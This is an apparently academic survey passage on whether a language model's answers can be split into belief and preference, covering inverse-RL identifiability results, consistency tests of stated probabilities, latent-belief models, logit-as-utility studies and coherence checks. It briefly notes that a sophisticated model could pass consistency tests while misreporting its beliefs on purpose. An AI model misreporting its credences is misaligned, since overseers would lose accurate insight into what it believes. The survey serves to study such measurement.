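For the top and bottom rows, the interaction is 0 + 2.6 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, although the evidence changed only the credence and the stakes changed only the utilities. In general, the interaction equals the change in credence times the change in (g_ill − g_well), divided by β. It is zero only if the new stakes add the same amount to Yes in both states, as a flat bonus for saying Yes would.

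Under any fixed stakes, this kind of agent's log-odds are a linear function of its credence. It therefore has to pass a different test, in which the middle row must lie the same fraction of the way between the outer rows in every column. In this table, it lies halfway in both columns. Passing the test doesn't fix the credences, which can still be shifted and stretched. For example, credences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 reproduce the table exactly if Yes is worth +1.2 when correct and −0.8 when wrong under equal stakes, and +3.4 and −0.6 under unequal stakes. Two anchors would again be enough to choose between these readings.

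The experimenter therefore has to decide how belief and stakes combine before interpreting the interaction. Data from many levels of evidence and stakes can support one rule over the other, but they can't rule out every combination of an unfamiliar rule and a violated restriction.

### Watching one agent in several environments

Some theorems in inverse reinforcement learning give guarantees for the same idea. The observer changes the environment instead of a prompt and assumes that the reward stays the same. All of these theorems also assume that the planner is known, so the no-free-lunch result doesn't apply to them.

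In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an agent that acts optimally for a reward attached to each state. In one of their examples, the agent always takes the shortest route through a maze to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y, which lies on a shortest route. A maze with different walls can distinguish these cases. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it values y too, and the distances indicate how much.

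They give a two-stage procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, eliminating half the candidates in each round. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state for good and a gamble that ends in the worst state with probability α and in the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's value. Halving the range of α in each round finds the values of all the states at the same time. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), and about thirty would be enough for a thousand states and a tolerance of 0.001.

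The gambles serve the same purpose as the roulette wheel in Anscombe and Aumann's derivation. Amin and Singh assume that the agent knows the chances, so its choices reveal only what each state is worth to it. Even then, the choices don't determine the unit or zero of the reward. They also can't rule out that the agent doesn't care about anything, since any behavior is optimal under a constant reward. Realistic experimenters also have less power. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares with a top reward of 10, the best estimate from a single maze still had a largest error above 5, so Amin and Singh also study how to pick informative mazes from a limited set.

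A softmax agent gives away more, because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature β as known. They first show how much one policy leaves open. Write s for a state, a for an action, T for the transition probabilities and v(s) for the value of being in a state. Then for any function v whatever, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

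r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

Observing an agent's choices under a second discount factor can rule out rewards that fit its choices under the first. Suppose an agent chooses between x units of reward now and y units one step later. At β = 1, its log-odds of taking the immediate reward are x − γy, where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.5 and the log-odds are 1, the rewards could be x = 1 and y = 0, or x = 2 and y = 2. At γ = 0.9, the first pair still gives log-odds of 1, but the second gives 0.2. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's choices under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the whole reward up to a constant if the two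 problems differ enough. The problems differ enough if no two value functions, unless one of them is constant, can have the same effect on the reward in both.

That condition is awkward to check, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each of the two environments contributes a matrix I − γT_a for every action a, where I is the identity matrix and T_a holds the transition probabilities for that action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the two environments' matrices, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank 2n − 1 (the rank is the number of linearly independent columns). They caution that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and Skalse and Abate's result on wrong discount factors is a reason to take this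 seriously.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A farmer's decisions can reveal whether she prefers to harvest in the sun, but not how much she enjoys sunshine itself, since nothing she does brings more of it. Whether a patient is already ill is also exogenous. The medical model's answers could at best show how much better Yes is than No for an ill patient, and would leave open whether the model prefers its patients to be healthy.

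These theorems assume that the agent sees the current state and knows the chances of each outcome, so the observer already knows the agent's credences and solves only for its preferences. For a language model, the literal environment also never varies, because choosing a token always appends that token. An experimenter can only describe different consequences in the prompt, and then has to assume that the model believes the description.

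### Recovering beliefs from known goals

One can also start from the preference part. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give an agent many goals and use its choices to work out the transition probabilities of its environment. They require only that the agent be competent, meaning that for every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

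Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with an unknown probability P. The experimenter offers an either-or goal. The robot succeeds if it first moves left and then at most k of its next ten presses open the door, or if it first moves right and then more than k of them do. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as likelier. If P is 0.8, the chance of at most 7 openings is 0.32 and the chance of at most 8 is 0.62, so a good agent moves right for k = 7 and left for k = 8. If P is 0.6, it switches between 5 and 6. The experimenter raises k from zero, notes where the robot switches, and divides by the number of presses. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment, with an error of at most

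|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.060 at n = 101 and 0.019 at n = 1,001. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

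They also prove that an agent that is good only at goals it can reach in one step need not reveal anything about these probabilities. A single Yes or No about a patient is also a one-step choice. The closest medical counterpart of the robot's task would be to bet either that at most k of the next ten such patients are ill or that more than k are.

The original theorem covers deterministic agents that see the whole state, and a language model that samples its answers isn't deterministic. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions. For random choices with N repetitions, which take goals of depth 2N + 1, the bound becomes

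|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and N = 100, this is 0.066, compared with 0.042 for a deterministic agent at the same depth. The result requires δ to be below one half because an agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin, and then does its best, succeeds half the time at any of these either-or goals. That is always at least half the best possible chance, but the agent's choices would carry no information about P.

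The theorem recovers the true transition probabilities, because an agent that ignored them couldn't be so competent. Calling the recovered model the agent's beliefs requires a further step, and Richens and colleagues say they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They do offer a variant in which the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model with the same error bound. The variant assumes that the agent has such a model, acts on it consistently, and adopts each goal it receives without any leaning of its own. For a tuned language model, this last assumption is the same as the neutral-stakes anchor.

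### Asking for probabilities

Economists ran into this problem when studying people, who rarely face a suitable series of experiments. A teenager may leave school because he expects little from further education, or because he expects a lot but hates studying. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski observes that choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers usually get round this by assuming what people expect. He argues that choices alone are not enough to tell these combinations apart, and that researchers would do better to ask people for their subjective probabilities.

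An answer to such a question is an anchor. Suppose the medical model, given the weak evidence in a separate conversation, puts the probability of illness at 0.73. If we take that answer at face value, a = 1 and the second reading of the first table is the right one. We can then check this with the strong evidence, for which the model should give 0.95. Smolin and Wilder anchor their model this way, by assuming that a language model's numerical reports are noisy but equal its belief on average.

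Manski was writing about people. Economists can pay the people they question under rules that make honest reports the most profitable, but those rules rely on the respondent wanting money. Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to justify a similar assumption about a language model, or to offer it a credible incentive in a simulated task.

### Stakes that carry evidence, and reports that training has shaped

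The exclusion restrictions are harder to defend for a language model than for a farmer, because the model receives both the evidence and the stakes as text. A doctor may write "a missed case would be fatal" because she suspects the disease, and a model trained on medical writing could well have learned this association. Evidence can also change the stakes, as when a test result points to an aggressive form of the disease that is worse to miss.

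The interaction test may not detect this. Suppose the sentence about missed diagnoses raises the log-odds of the model's credence by 0.5 and its leaning by 1.5. The right-hand column of the first table is still higher by 2 in both rows, so the interaction is still zero. The experimenter would attribute the whole increase to preference, though a quarter of it comes from belief.

The prompt can reduce this danger by saying that somebody assigned the costs by lottery, without seeing the notes, so that a reasonable reader would learn nothing about the patient from the costs. The experimenter can also ask for the probability of illness with and without the sentence about costs, and see whether it changes. Smolin and Wilder express the same stakes as a threshold of 33%, as missed cases costing twice as much as false alarms, and as a bet at two to one. A hint about the patient would probably not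 be equally strong in all three, so agreement between the answers would be some evidence against a leak, though a hint common to all three would go unnoticed.

Suppose the first reading is true, so the model's credences are 0.50 and 0.88, but fine-tuning has taught it to overstate every probability it reports by 1 on the log-odds scale. It then reports 0.73 and 0.95. Both reports fit the second reading exactly, as do all four entries in the table. Comparing the reports with the patients' outcomes would show that the reports are too high, but not whether the model has mistaken beliefs or misreports accurate ones.

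A partial reply is to use anchors that could fail for different reasons. The experimenter can check the model's reports against coins and groups of known composition, and can check the leaning implied by the reports against the one measured with the coin. If the report gives a credence of 0.73 and the coin gives 0.50, at least one anchor is wrong. If they agree, a sceptic has to suppose that training distorted both by the same amount. That could happen. Training might have shaped the model's answers about realistic patients but not its answers about coins, in which case the coin measurement would miss the leaning and the report would be inflated to match. But this is a specific claim about the model's training, and the experimenter could test it by making the artificial cases gradually more realistic.

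## Experiments that test language models for a single underlying belief

A model's stated probability helps split its answers into belief and preference only if the credence behind it also determines those answers. A model could report a probability of 0.73 for a patient and then choose between Yes and No on some other basis. In 2026, several groups tested how much of real models' behavior a single belief, or a single set of preferences, explains.

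### When a report contains the whole belief

Yamin and colleagues compare a model's reported probabilities with its decisions without assuming any particular utilities. They consider a broad class of agents called perturbed utility maximisers, which set their choice probabilities so as to

maximise Σ_a π(a|x) EU(a|x) − C(π)

As before, EU(a|x) is the expected utility of action a. The penalty C depends only on the choice probabilities. It is strictly convex (curved upwards like a bowl), so the problem has one solution. If C is β times the negative entropy, the agent's choice probabilities are a softmax of expected utility. Other penalties describe agents whose utilities have a random component, or who guard against the worst of several possible utility functions.

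They restrict preferences by requiring that the utility u(a,θ) not depend on the prompt x. This excludes every split in which the leaning differs from patient to patient. For example, it would exclude a model that answers Yes more readily about elderly patients because raters preferred caution with those patients.

C can't depend on the prompt either, which matters for fine-tuned models. Yamin and colleagues mention the KL divergence from a baseline policy as one possible C, but this only works if the baseline is the same for every prompt. A real reference model's probabilities change with the notes in the prompt, and this can change the tuned model's answer even when its credence about the patient stays the same. A tuned model could therefore report its credence accurately and still fail the tests.

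The first test is for sufficiency. In this class of agents, the notes affect the action only through the credence, so anyone who knows the credence learns nothing more about the patient from the action. Suppose the medical model reports 0.6 for each of 100 patients, 60 of whom are ill. It answers Yes for 50 patients, 40 of them ill, and No for the other 50, 20 of them ill. The reports are perfectly calibrated, but they fail the test. The chance of illness is 80% after a Yes and 40% after a No, so something in the notes influenced the answers without influencing the reports.

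The second test is for monotonicity. As the reported probability of illness rises, the agent should move towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. Let d_a be the utility of action a when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is well, and let π(a) be the share of choices that go to action a. The average Σ_a π(a) d_a must never fall as the reported probability rises. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for declaring the patient healthy. If the shares of these actions are 10%, 20% and 70%, the average is 0.2. If they change to 20%, 50% and 30% at a higher probability, the average rises to 0.45, as the rule requires. At a still higher probability, the agent can defer less often without breaking the rule, provided it diagnoses the illness instead.

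Yamin and colleagues don't know d, so they search for the values between 0 and 1 that maximize the smallest rise in the average from one group of reports to the next. A positive result means that the average can rise at every step, while a negative result means that it falls somewhere whatever the utilities are.

Yamin and colleagues' Proposition 5 shows that the reports pass both tests if and only if some agent that believes them, with some utilities and some convex penalty, would produce the same data. No further test of this kind is therefore possible. They describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting on purpose.

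Even an honest pass wouldn't determine how high the credence is. With two states, replacing reports of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 preserves their order and still separates the same patients, so the results of both tests stay the same. The agents with credences of 0.2 and 0.5 and compensating stakes would therefore both pass. An agent whose credences were the reverse of its reports, with 0.2 in place of 0.8, would also pass, because the search over utilities can reverse the utilities too.

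### Sixteen combinations of model and task

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient records, for structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probabilistic models that an expert in paediatric medicine had built for children with fever or persistent crying. For each task, they drew 200 patients and presented each one five times to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. It gave its probability of the condition in a separate conversation so that neither answer could influence the other.

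Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of the failure by how much better they could predict a patient's true condition from the report and the action together than from the report alone. In the example of 100 patients, adding the action lowers the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.20, an improvement of 17%. The table gives the averages over the four tasks and the average result of the monotonicity search.

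| Model | Improvement from knowing the action | 95% interval | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but heart disease is an exception, with improvements of 22.4% for DeepSeek R1 and 18.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, about as large as in the invented example.

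The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the whole confidence interval lay above zero. In six it touched zero without going below it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the rule. On diabetes, no model's interval lay entirely above zero.

These results count against the simple reading that the reported number is the model's whole belief and that its preferences are the same for every patient. They don't show which assumption is wrong. The report may leave out part of the belief, or the preferences may vary with the notes. The model may also use one belief for both answers but report it imprecisely. For instance, if it rounded credences of 0.65 and 0.75 to 0.7, its actions would still reflect a difference missing from its reports.

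Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reported probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by its probability that the patient smokes. The models' errors on this test were usually much larger than a statistical baseline's, and the models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

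### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for imprecise reports. They treat the belief as a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that each answer reflects only noisily. Given z, a model's answers to different questions about a case are independent of one another. For a yes-or-no decision j, their main model is

log-odds of acting = α_j + κ_j × (log-odds of z), with κ_j > 0

Stated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. The distribution has mean z, and a larger φ makes the stated probabilities cluster more tightly around it. With φ = 20, a belief of z = 0.6 produces stated probabilities with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The parameters α_j, κ_j and φ are the same for every case, so only z can account for differences between patients.

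The researchers asked each of nine language models 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

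Three questions asked for a probability, either as a number, as one of five ranges or on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these gave no particular rule, and the other 12 presented four sets of stakes, each in three equivalent forms: a threshold, relative costs and a bet. The thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, so a fairly low probability was always enough to favour acting.

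Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models scored much lower.

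A harder test held out one way of stating the stakes, one domain, or both. The equation given earlier then had to predict the held-out decisions from the threshold in the prompt, with one α and one κ for all decisions.

For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. A formula that only summarised how the model answered one kind of question would probably have failed on a new kind.

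These predictions rule out many of the splits that a single distribution over Yes and No permits. If a model's answers came from a separate leaning for each patient and each question, its probability reports wouldn't predict its bets. A leaning towards screening elderly patients might explain the screening decisions, but it wouldn't explain why the model also stated higher probabilities for those patients and placed more bets on them.

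The researchers also gave each case a second hidden number in addition to z, which could have represented a disposition that varied between cases independently of the belief. This barely changed the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. More flexible curves relating z to the answers didn't improve them either. These results are reasonable evidence against a large second influence, though a small one could have gone undetected. They don't rule out a leaning that varies from patient to patient and shifts the reports and decisions together, because z would include it.

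### How the stated probability sets the scale

Only the stated number fixes the level of z. Without it, a constant could be added to the log-odds of every z and offset by changing the α_j. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of every z and subtracting κ_j from each α_j leaves the probabilities of all 13 decisions unchanged.

The instructed thresholds provide a partial check. The fitted model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equal −α_j/κ_j, which Smolin and Wilder convert into a probability and compare with the threshold in the prompt. Consider a model that follows the instructions exactly but overstates every probability it reports by 1 on the log-odds scale. Because the reports set the scale of z, its fitted thresholds would be too high:

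| Threshold in the prompt | Fitted threshold if reports are too high by 1 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 40.5% |
| 33.3% | 57.6% |

Smolin and Wilder plot probability thresholds for three models. Those of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, were closest to the instructed values. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on how the prompt stated the stakes. Models often had a higher threshold for placing a bet than for making an equivalent decision.

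For the strongest model, the two anchors, its reports and its decisions, roughly agree. Someone who thinks its reports are inflated has to suppose that its decisions lean towards acting by the same amount. That reading fits the data equally well, but it allows far fewer splits than we started with, because one shift has to account for both the stated number and all 13 decisions.

A mismatch between a model's stated probability and its bets is harder to interpret. If a model gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet at two to one, it passes up an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Its real credence may be below one third, or it may dislike betting. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their beliefs, and concluded that the models' confidence didn't match their actions. Yamin and colleagues object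 that this work has no formal account of when confidence and actions should match. Without such an account, a mismatch rules out only the split in which the stated number is the credence and the model maximises its expected winnings.

In practice, a single stated probability may be nearly as useful as the full set of answers. Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other answers from that number alone, then from all the remaining answers. They divided the first method's concordance above 0.5 by the second's, so concordances of 0.87 and 0.90 would give 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. For the best models, the single number recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models' reports were considerably worse summaries. A report that was too high by a constant amount would predict just as well, so this figure measures how informative the reports are, not whether they are too high or too low.

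### Sampled answers, stated numbers and token probabilities

The medical model's 0.8 is a token probability, which we can read off the output layer without drawing any samples. Smolin and Wilder's data are different. Their prompts told the model to reason first and then answer, and they recorded one sampled answer to each question. If r is a passage of reasoning, the probability of such an answer is

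π(Yes|x) = Σ_r π(r|x) π(Yes|x,r)

A model might answer Yes 95% of the time after half of its lines of reasoning and 65% of the time after the other half. It would then say Yes in 80% of samples, although the probability of Yes is never 0.8 when it answers. The token probability of Yes directly after the prompt, before any reasoning, could differ from all of these.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's reported probabilities depend on the reasoning it writes first. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five probability reports after each passage. About half of the variation in the reports for a case came from differences between the passages. Reports also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage.

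This makes it harder to speak of a single credence that a model has after a prompt, since the credence may depend on what the model happens to write next. It could also explain some of the failures of sufficiency. Yamin and colleagues collected reports and actions in separate conversations, and a model may have reasoned its way to a different belief in each. An action could then have fitted the belief in its own conversation and still have carried information that the report from the other conversation lacked.

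Stated numbers and token probabilities can also respond differently to the same change. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared the two in ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model. When the questions moved from common topics to rarer ones, confidence based on token probabilities became very low, while the models' stated confidence remained too high. Both measures tracked the models' knowledge better on rare questions, but the token probabilities improved more. The models are old, and the pattern may have changed. Still, a result about one kind of data may not hold for the other, so splitting the token probability 0.8 into belief and preference requires evidence about token probabilities.

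### Trying to recover both parts from choices

Smolin and Wilder used stated probabilities to help measure belief, but Helzner tried to estimate beliefs, utilities and sensitivity (the inverse of the temperature) from choices alone. He first simulated agents whose true parameter values he knew, so he could check the estimates. He fixed the utility of the worst of three outcomes at 0 and the best at 1, leaving only the middle one to estimate. Each outcome had the same utility in every state, so state-dependent utility couldn't cause ambiguity.

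Different combinations of beliefs and utilities could still explain the same choice. If an option's believed chances of the worst, middle and best outcomes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its expected utility is 0.5 when the middle outcome is worth 0.4. If the believed chances are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45, the expected utility is the same when the middle outcome is worth 0.2. A single choice can't distinguish these combinations, and estimates of both beliefs and utilities remained imprecise in realistic samples. Sensitivity was much easier to recover, and the 90% interval contained its true value in 45 of 50 simulations.

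Adding choices between lotteries with known chances made little difference, although such choices can identify the utilities in principle. Helzner compared a set of 50 choices under uncertainty with a mixed set of 25 such choices and 25 between lotteries where the chances were known. The mixed set narrowed the intervals for the utilities by about 0.8% and didn't detectably reduce the errors. He had not designed the lotteries to be as informative as possible, so better ones might help more.

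The intervals for every parameter passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether they contain the true values as often as they should. Wide intervals can be perfectly calibrated, so passing isn't evidence that the data have separated belief from preference.

Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several urns to gamble on, with about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. The analysis supported an effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. It couldn't identify the beliefs at all, because the belief part had 64 free parameters in the insurance task and 96 in the urn task, while 30 options give at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. More choices among the same options would not have changed this. The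 experiment can therefore rule out some levels of sensitivity, but many different combinations of beliefs and utilities would produce the same choices.

### Reading logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, put the relevant facts in the prompt so that they don't have to estimate the model's beliefs. Each prompt gives the expected return and standard deviation of two investment portfolios, and the model answers with the letter A or B. Buchanan and Foster interpret the logits of the two letters as utilities, up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. They read the logits directly for seven open models and estimate the same quantities for five closed models, mostly from repeated answers.

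They assume that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²)

where b measures risk aversion. One portfolio might return 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second has 6 more points of return, and its value in the brackets is higher by 957. An agent prefers it if b is below 6/957, or about 0.0063. All twelve models had positive values of b, from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3, so these two would disagree about which portfolio to choose.

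Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But when portfolios A and B were identical, several models still put nearly all their probability on one letter. Qwen 3 14B's score on this test corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1. Buchanan and Foster sensibly removed this bias from their estimates by swapping the labels and averaging the two results. The bias shows that a raw logit can't simply be the utility of the option it stands for.

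Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both others should leave the odds between them unchanged. The score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. If logits are utilities, they depend on what else is in the prompt, which violates Yamin and colleagues' restriction. Buchanan and Foster interpret this to mean that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't.

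The estimate of risk aversion assumes that the model believes the stated returns and risks. Suppose a model expects the bracketed term to be three times what the prompt implies, perhaps because it has learned that advertisements understate risk. With a true b of 0.0038, it would make the same choices as a model that believed the prompt and had a b of 0.0114. The experiment rules out indifference to risk for a model that believes the prompt, but it can't distinguish a strong dislike of risk from a belief that the risks are greater than stated.

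Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of b, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and its choices matched them closely. They describe this as installing a preference, but training that changed how risky the model took the portfolios to be could have produced the same choices. The result therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the model's preferences or its beliefs.

### Fitted preferences that fail as incentives

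If a fitted utility is a preference in the ordinary sense, it should influence behaviour outside the questions used to fit it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving a number of people of one nationality or another, and fitted a utility to every outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

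The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the model's text won. In each pair of prompts, one offered an outcome the model had ranked high and the other offered an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two texts without seeing the incentives.

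| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | Clear improvement, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome over dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Explicit urging to do well over no urging | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer over "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 28 cases cover seven models on four tasks each. The models could evidently write better when told to, and the judges could notice the improvement. Prompts offering preferred outcomes also produced no better writing than the ordinary competition prompt without urging, so the models hadn't already reached their limit. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

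Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to take utilities fitted to one kind of question as the preference part of a model's behaviour in general. But an incentive also depends on belief. For an expected-utility agent, the benefit of extra effort is

(increase in the chance of winning) × (chance that the sponsor pays) × (utility of the outcome)

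If a model believed that the competition was fictional, or that extra effort wouldn't affect the judges, the second factor would be near zero and the model would have no reason to try harder, however much it cared about the outcome.

The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt named no sponsor, and won only 40.5% of the comparisons. So the consequences in the prompt did affect the writing. The models may have believed the harmful promise, which would make disbelief a poor explanation for the other result. Or training may have taught them to respond badly to harmful requests whether or not they believed the promise. The data rule out a model that has the fitted utilities, believes the promise, thinks effort matters and acts accordingly, but they don't show which of those assumptions is false.

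## Coherence, charity and internal states as further constraints

When two splits predict the same answers, an observer needs some other reason to choose between them. The observer could require the beliefs to be coherent. For example, credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1, while no such rule links the rewards for different answers. The observer could also choose the split that makes the model look most reasonable, or search inside the network for separate parts that function as belief and preference.

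### Coherent priors for two questions

Suppose the medical model answers two questions about the same patient in separate conversations. It outputs Yes with probability 0.8 to "Is the patient ill?" and with probability 0.4 to "Is the patient healthy?", where healthy means not ill. If the belief part for each question is the model's credence that Yes is the right answer, coherence requires the two credences to add up to 1. The output probabilities add up to 1.2, which rules out the split that counts them entirely as belief.

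It allows any credence in illness strictly between 0 and 1, each with its own rewards. The table gives five of these splits at β = 1. The last two columns show how much higher the reward is for Yes than for No.

| Credence in illness | Gap for "Is the patient ill?" | Gap for "Is the patient healthy?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.386 | −0.405 |
| 0.6 | 0.981 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.981 |
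| 0.9 | −0.811 | 1.792 |

The two gaps add up to 0.981 in every row, so coherence determines the model's total leaning towards the word Yes. If we also assumed that this leaning was equally strong for both questions, only the third row would remain. But that is an assumption about preferences, and coherence does not support it.

Now suppose the answers had been 0.8 and 0.2. The split with no reward would then pass the coherence test, but so would a credence of 0.5 with a reward gap of 1.386 for the first question and −1.386 for the second. In the second split, training has taught the model to favour a diagnosis of illness however the question is worded. Raters who feared missed diagnoses could easily produce this preference, and the coherence test can't detect it because it changes the answers in the same way as a higher credence in illness.

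Asking about more statements does little to separate belief from preference. Two basic statements, such as "the patient is ill" and "the patient smokes", can be true or false in four combinations, so a coherent set of credences has three free numbers. These combinations yield 14 statements that are neither certain nor impossible, and a model's answers to them give 14 log-odds. But each question has its own unknown reward gap, so every coherent set of credences that gives all four combinations nonzero probability fits the answers. Rewording a question doesn't help much either. Suppose the model says Yes with probability 0.8 to one wording and 0.7 to another. The credence must be the same for both, so the reward gaps must differ by 0.539, but the value of each gap remains undetermined.

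Requiring coherence could also exclude the correct split. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can actually hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities. For such an agent, the requirement would wrongly count part of an inconsistent belief as a preference.

### How coherent current models are

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests coherence by asking models to forecast the probabilities of related political, economic, technological and social events. It checks whether the answers follow three rules. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility must add up to 1, an event can't be less probable than a more specific version of it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

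Anyone who bets on credences that break such rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If the medical model's 0.8 and 0.4 were credences, its fair price would be £0.80 for a ticket that pays £1 if the patient is ill, and £0.40 for one that pays £1 if the patient is healthy. Buying both tickets at those prices would cost £1.20 and return £1 in either case.

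Answers from separate conversations often violated the rules of probability, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of coherent belief, because a model that can see its earlier answer can subtract it from 1. Disagreement between conversations is also ambiguous, because a model can reason its way to a different belief in each.

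Coherence over time is a further demand. If an agent learns something new, Bayes' rule says what its credence should become, given its earlier credence and how likely the evidence was in each state of the world. In 1988 the economist Arnold Zellner described updating as an information processing rule, a procedure that turns earlier information and new data into an updated belief. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) gives his measure of the information that such a procedure loses or invents. With p(θ|e) as the Bayesian credence after evidence e, and p_new as the credence the agent actually adopts, the measure is

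gap = Σ_θ p_new(θ) log( p_new(θ) / p(θ|e) )

This is another KL divergence, and it is zero only if the agent follows Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a patient is ill, then sees a test result that is four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. Bayes' rule gives 0.8. If the agent moves only to 0.7, the gap is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028.

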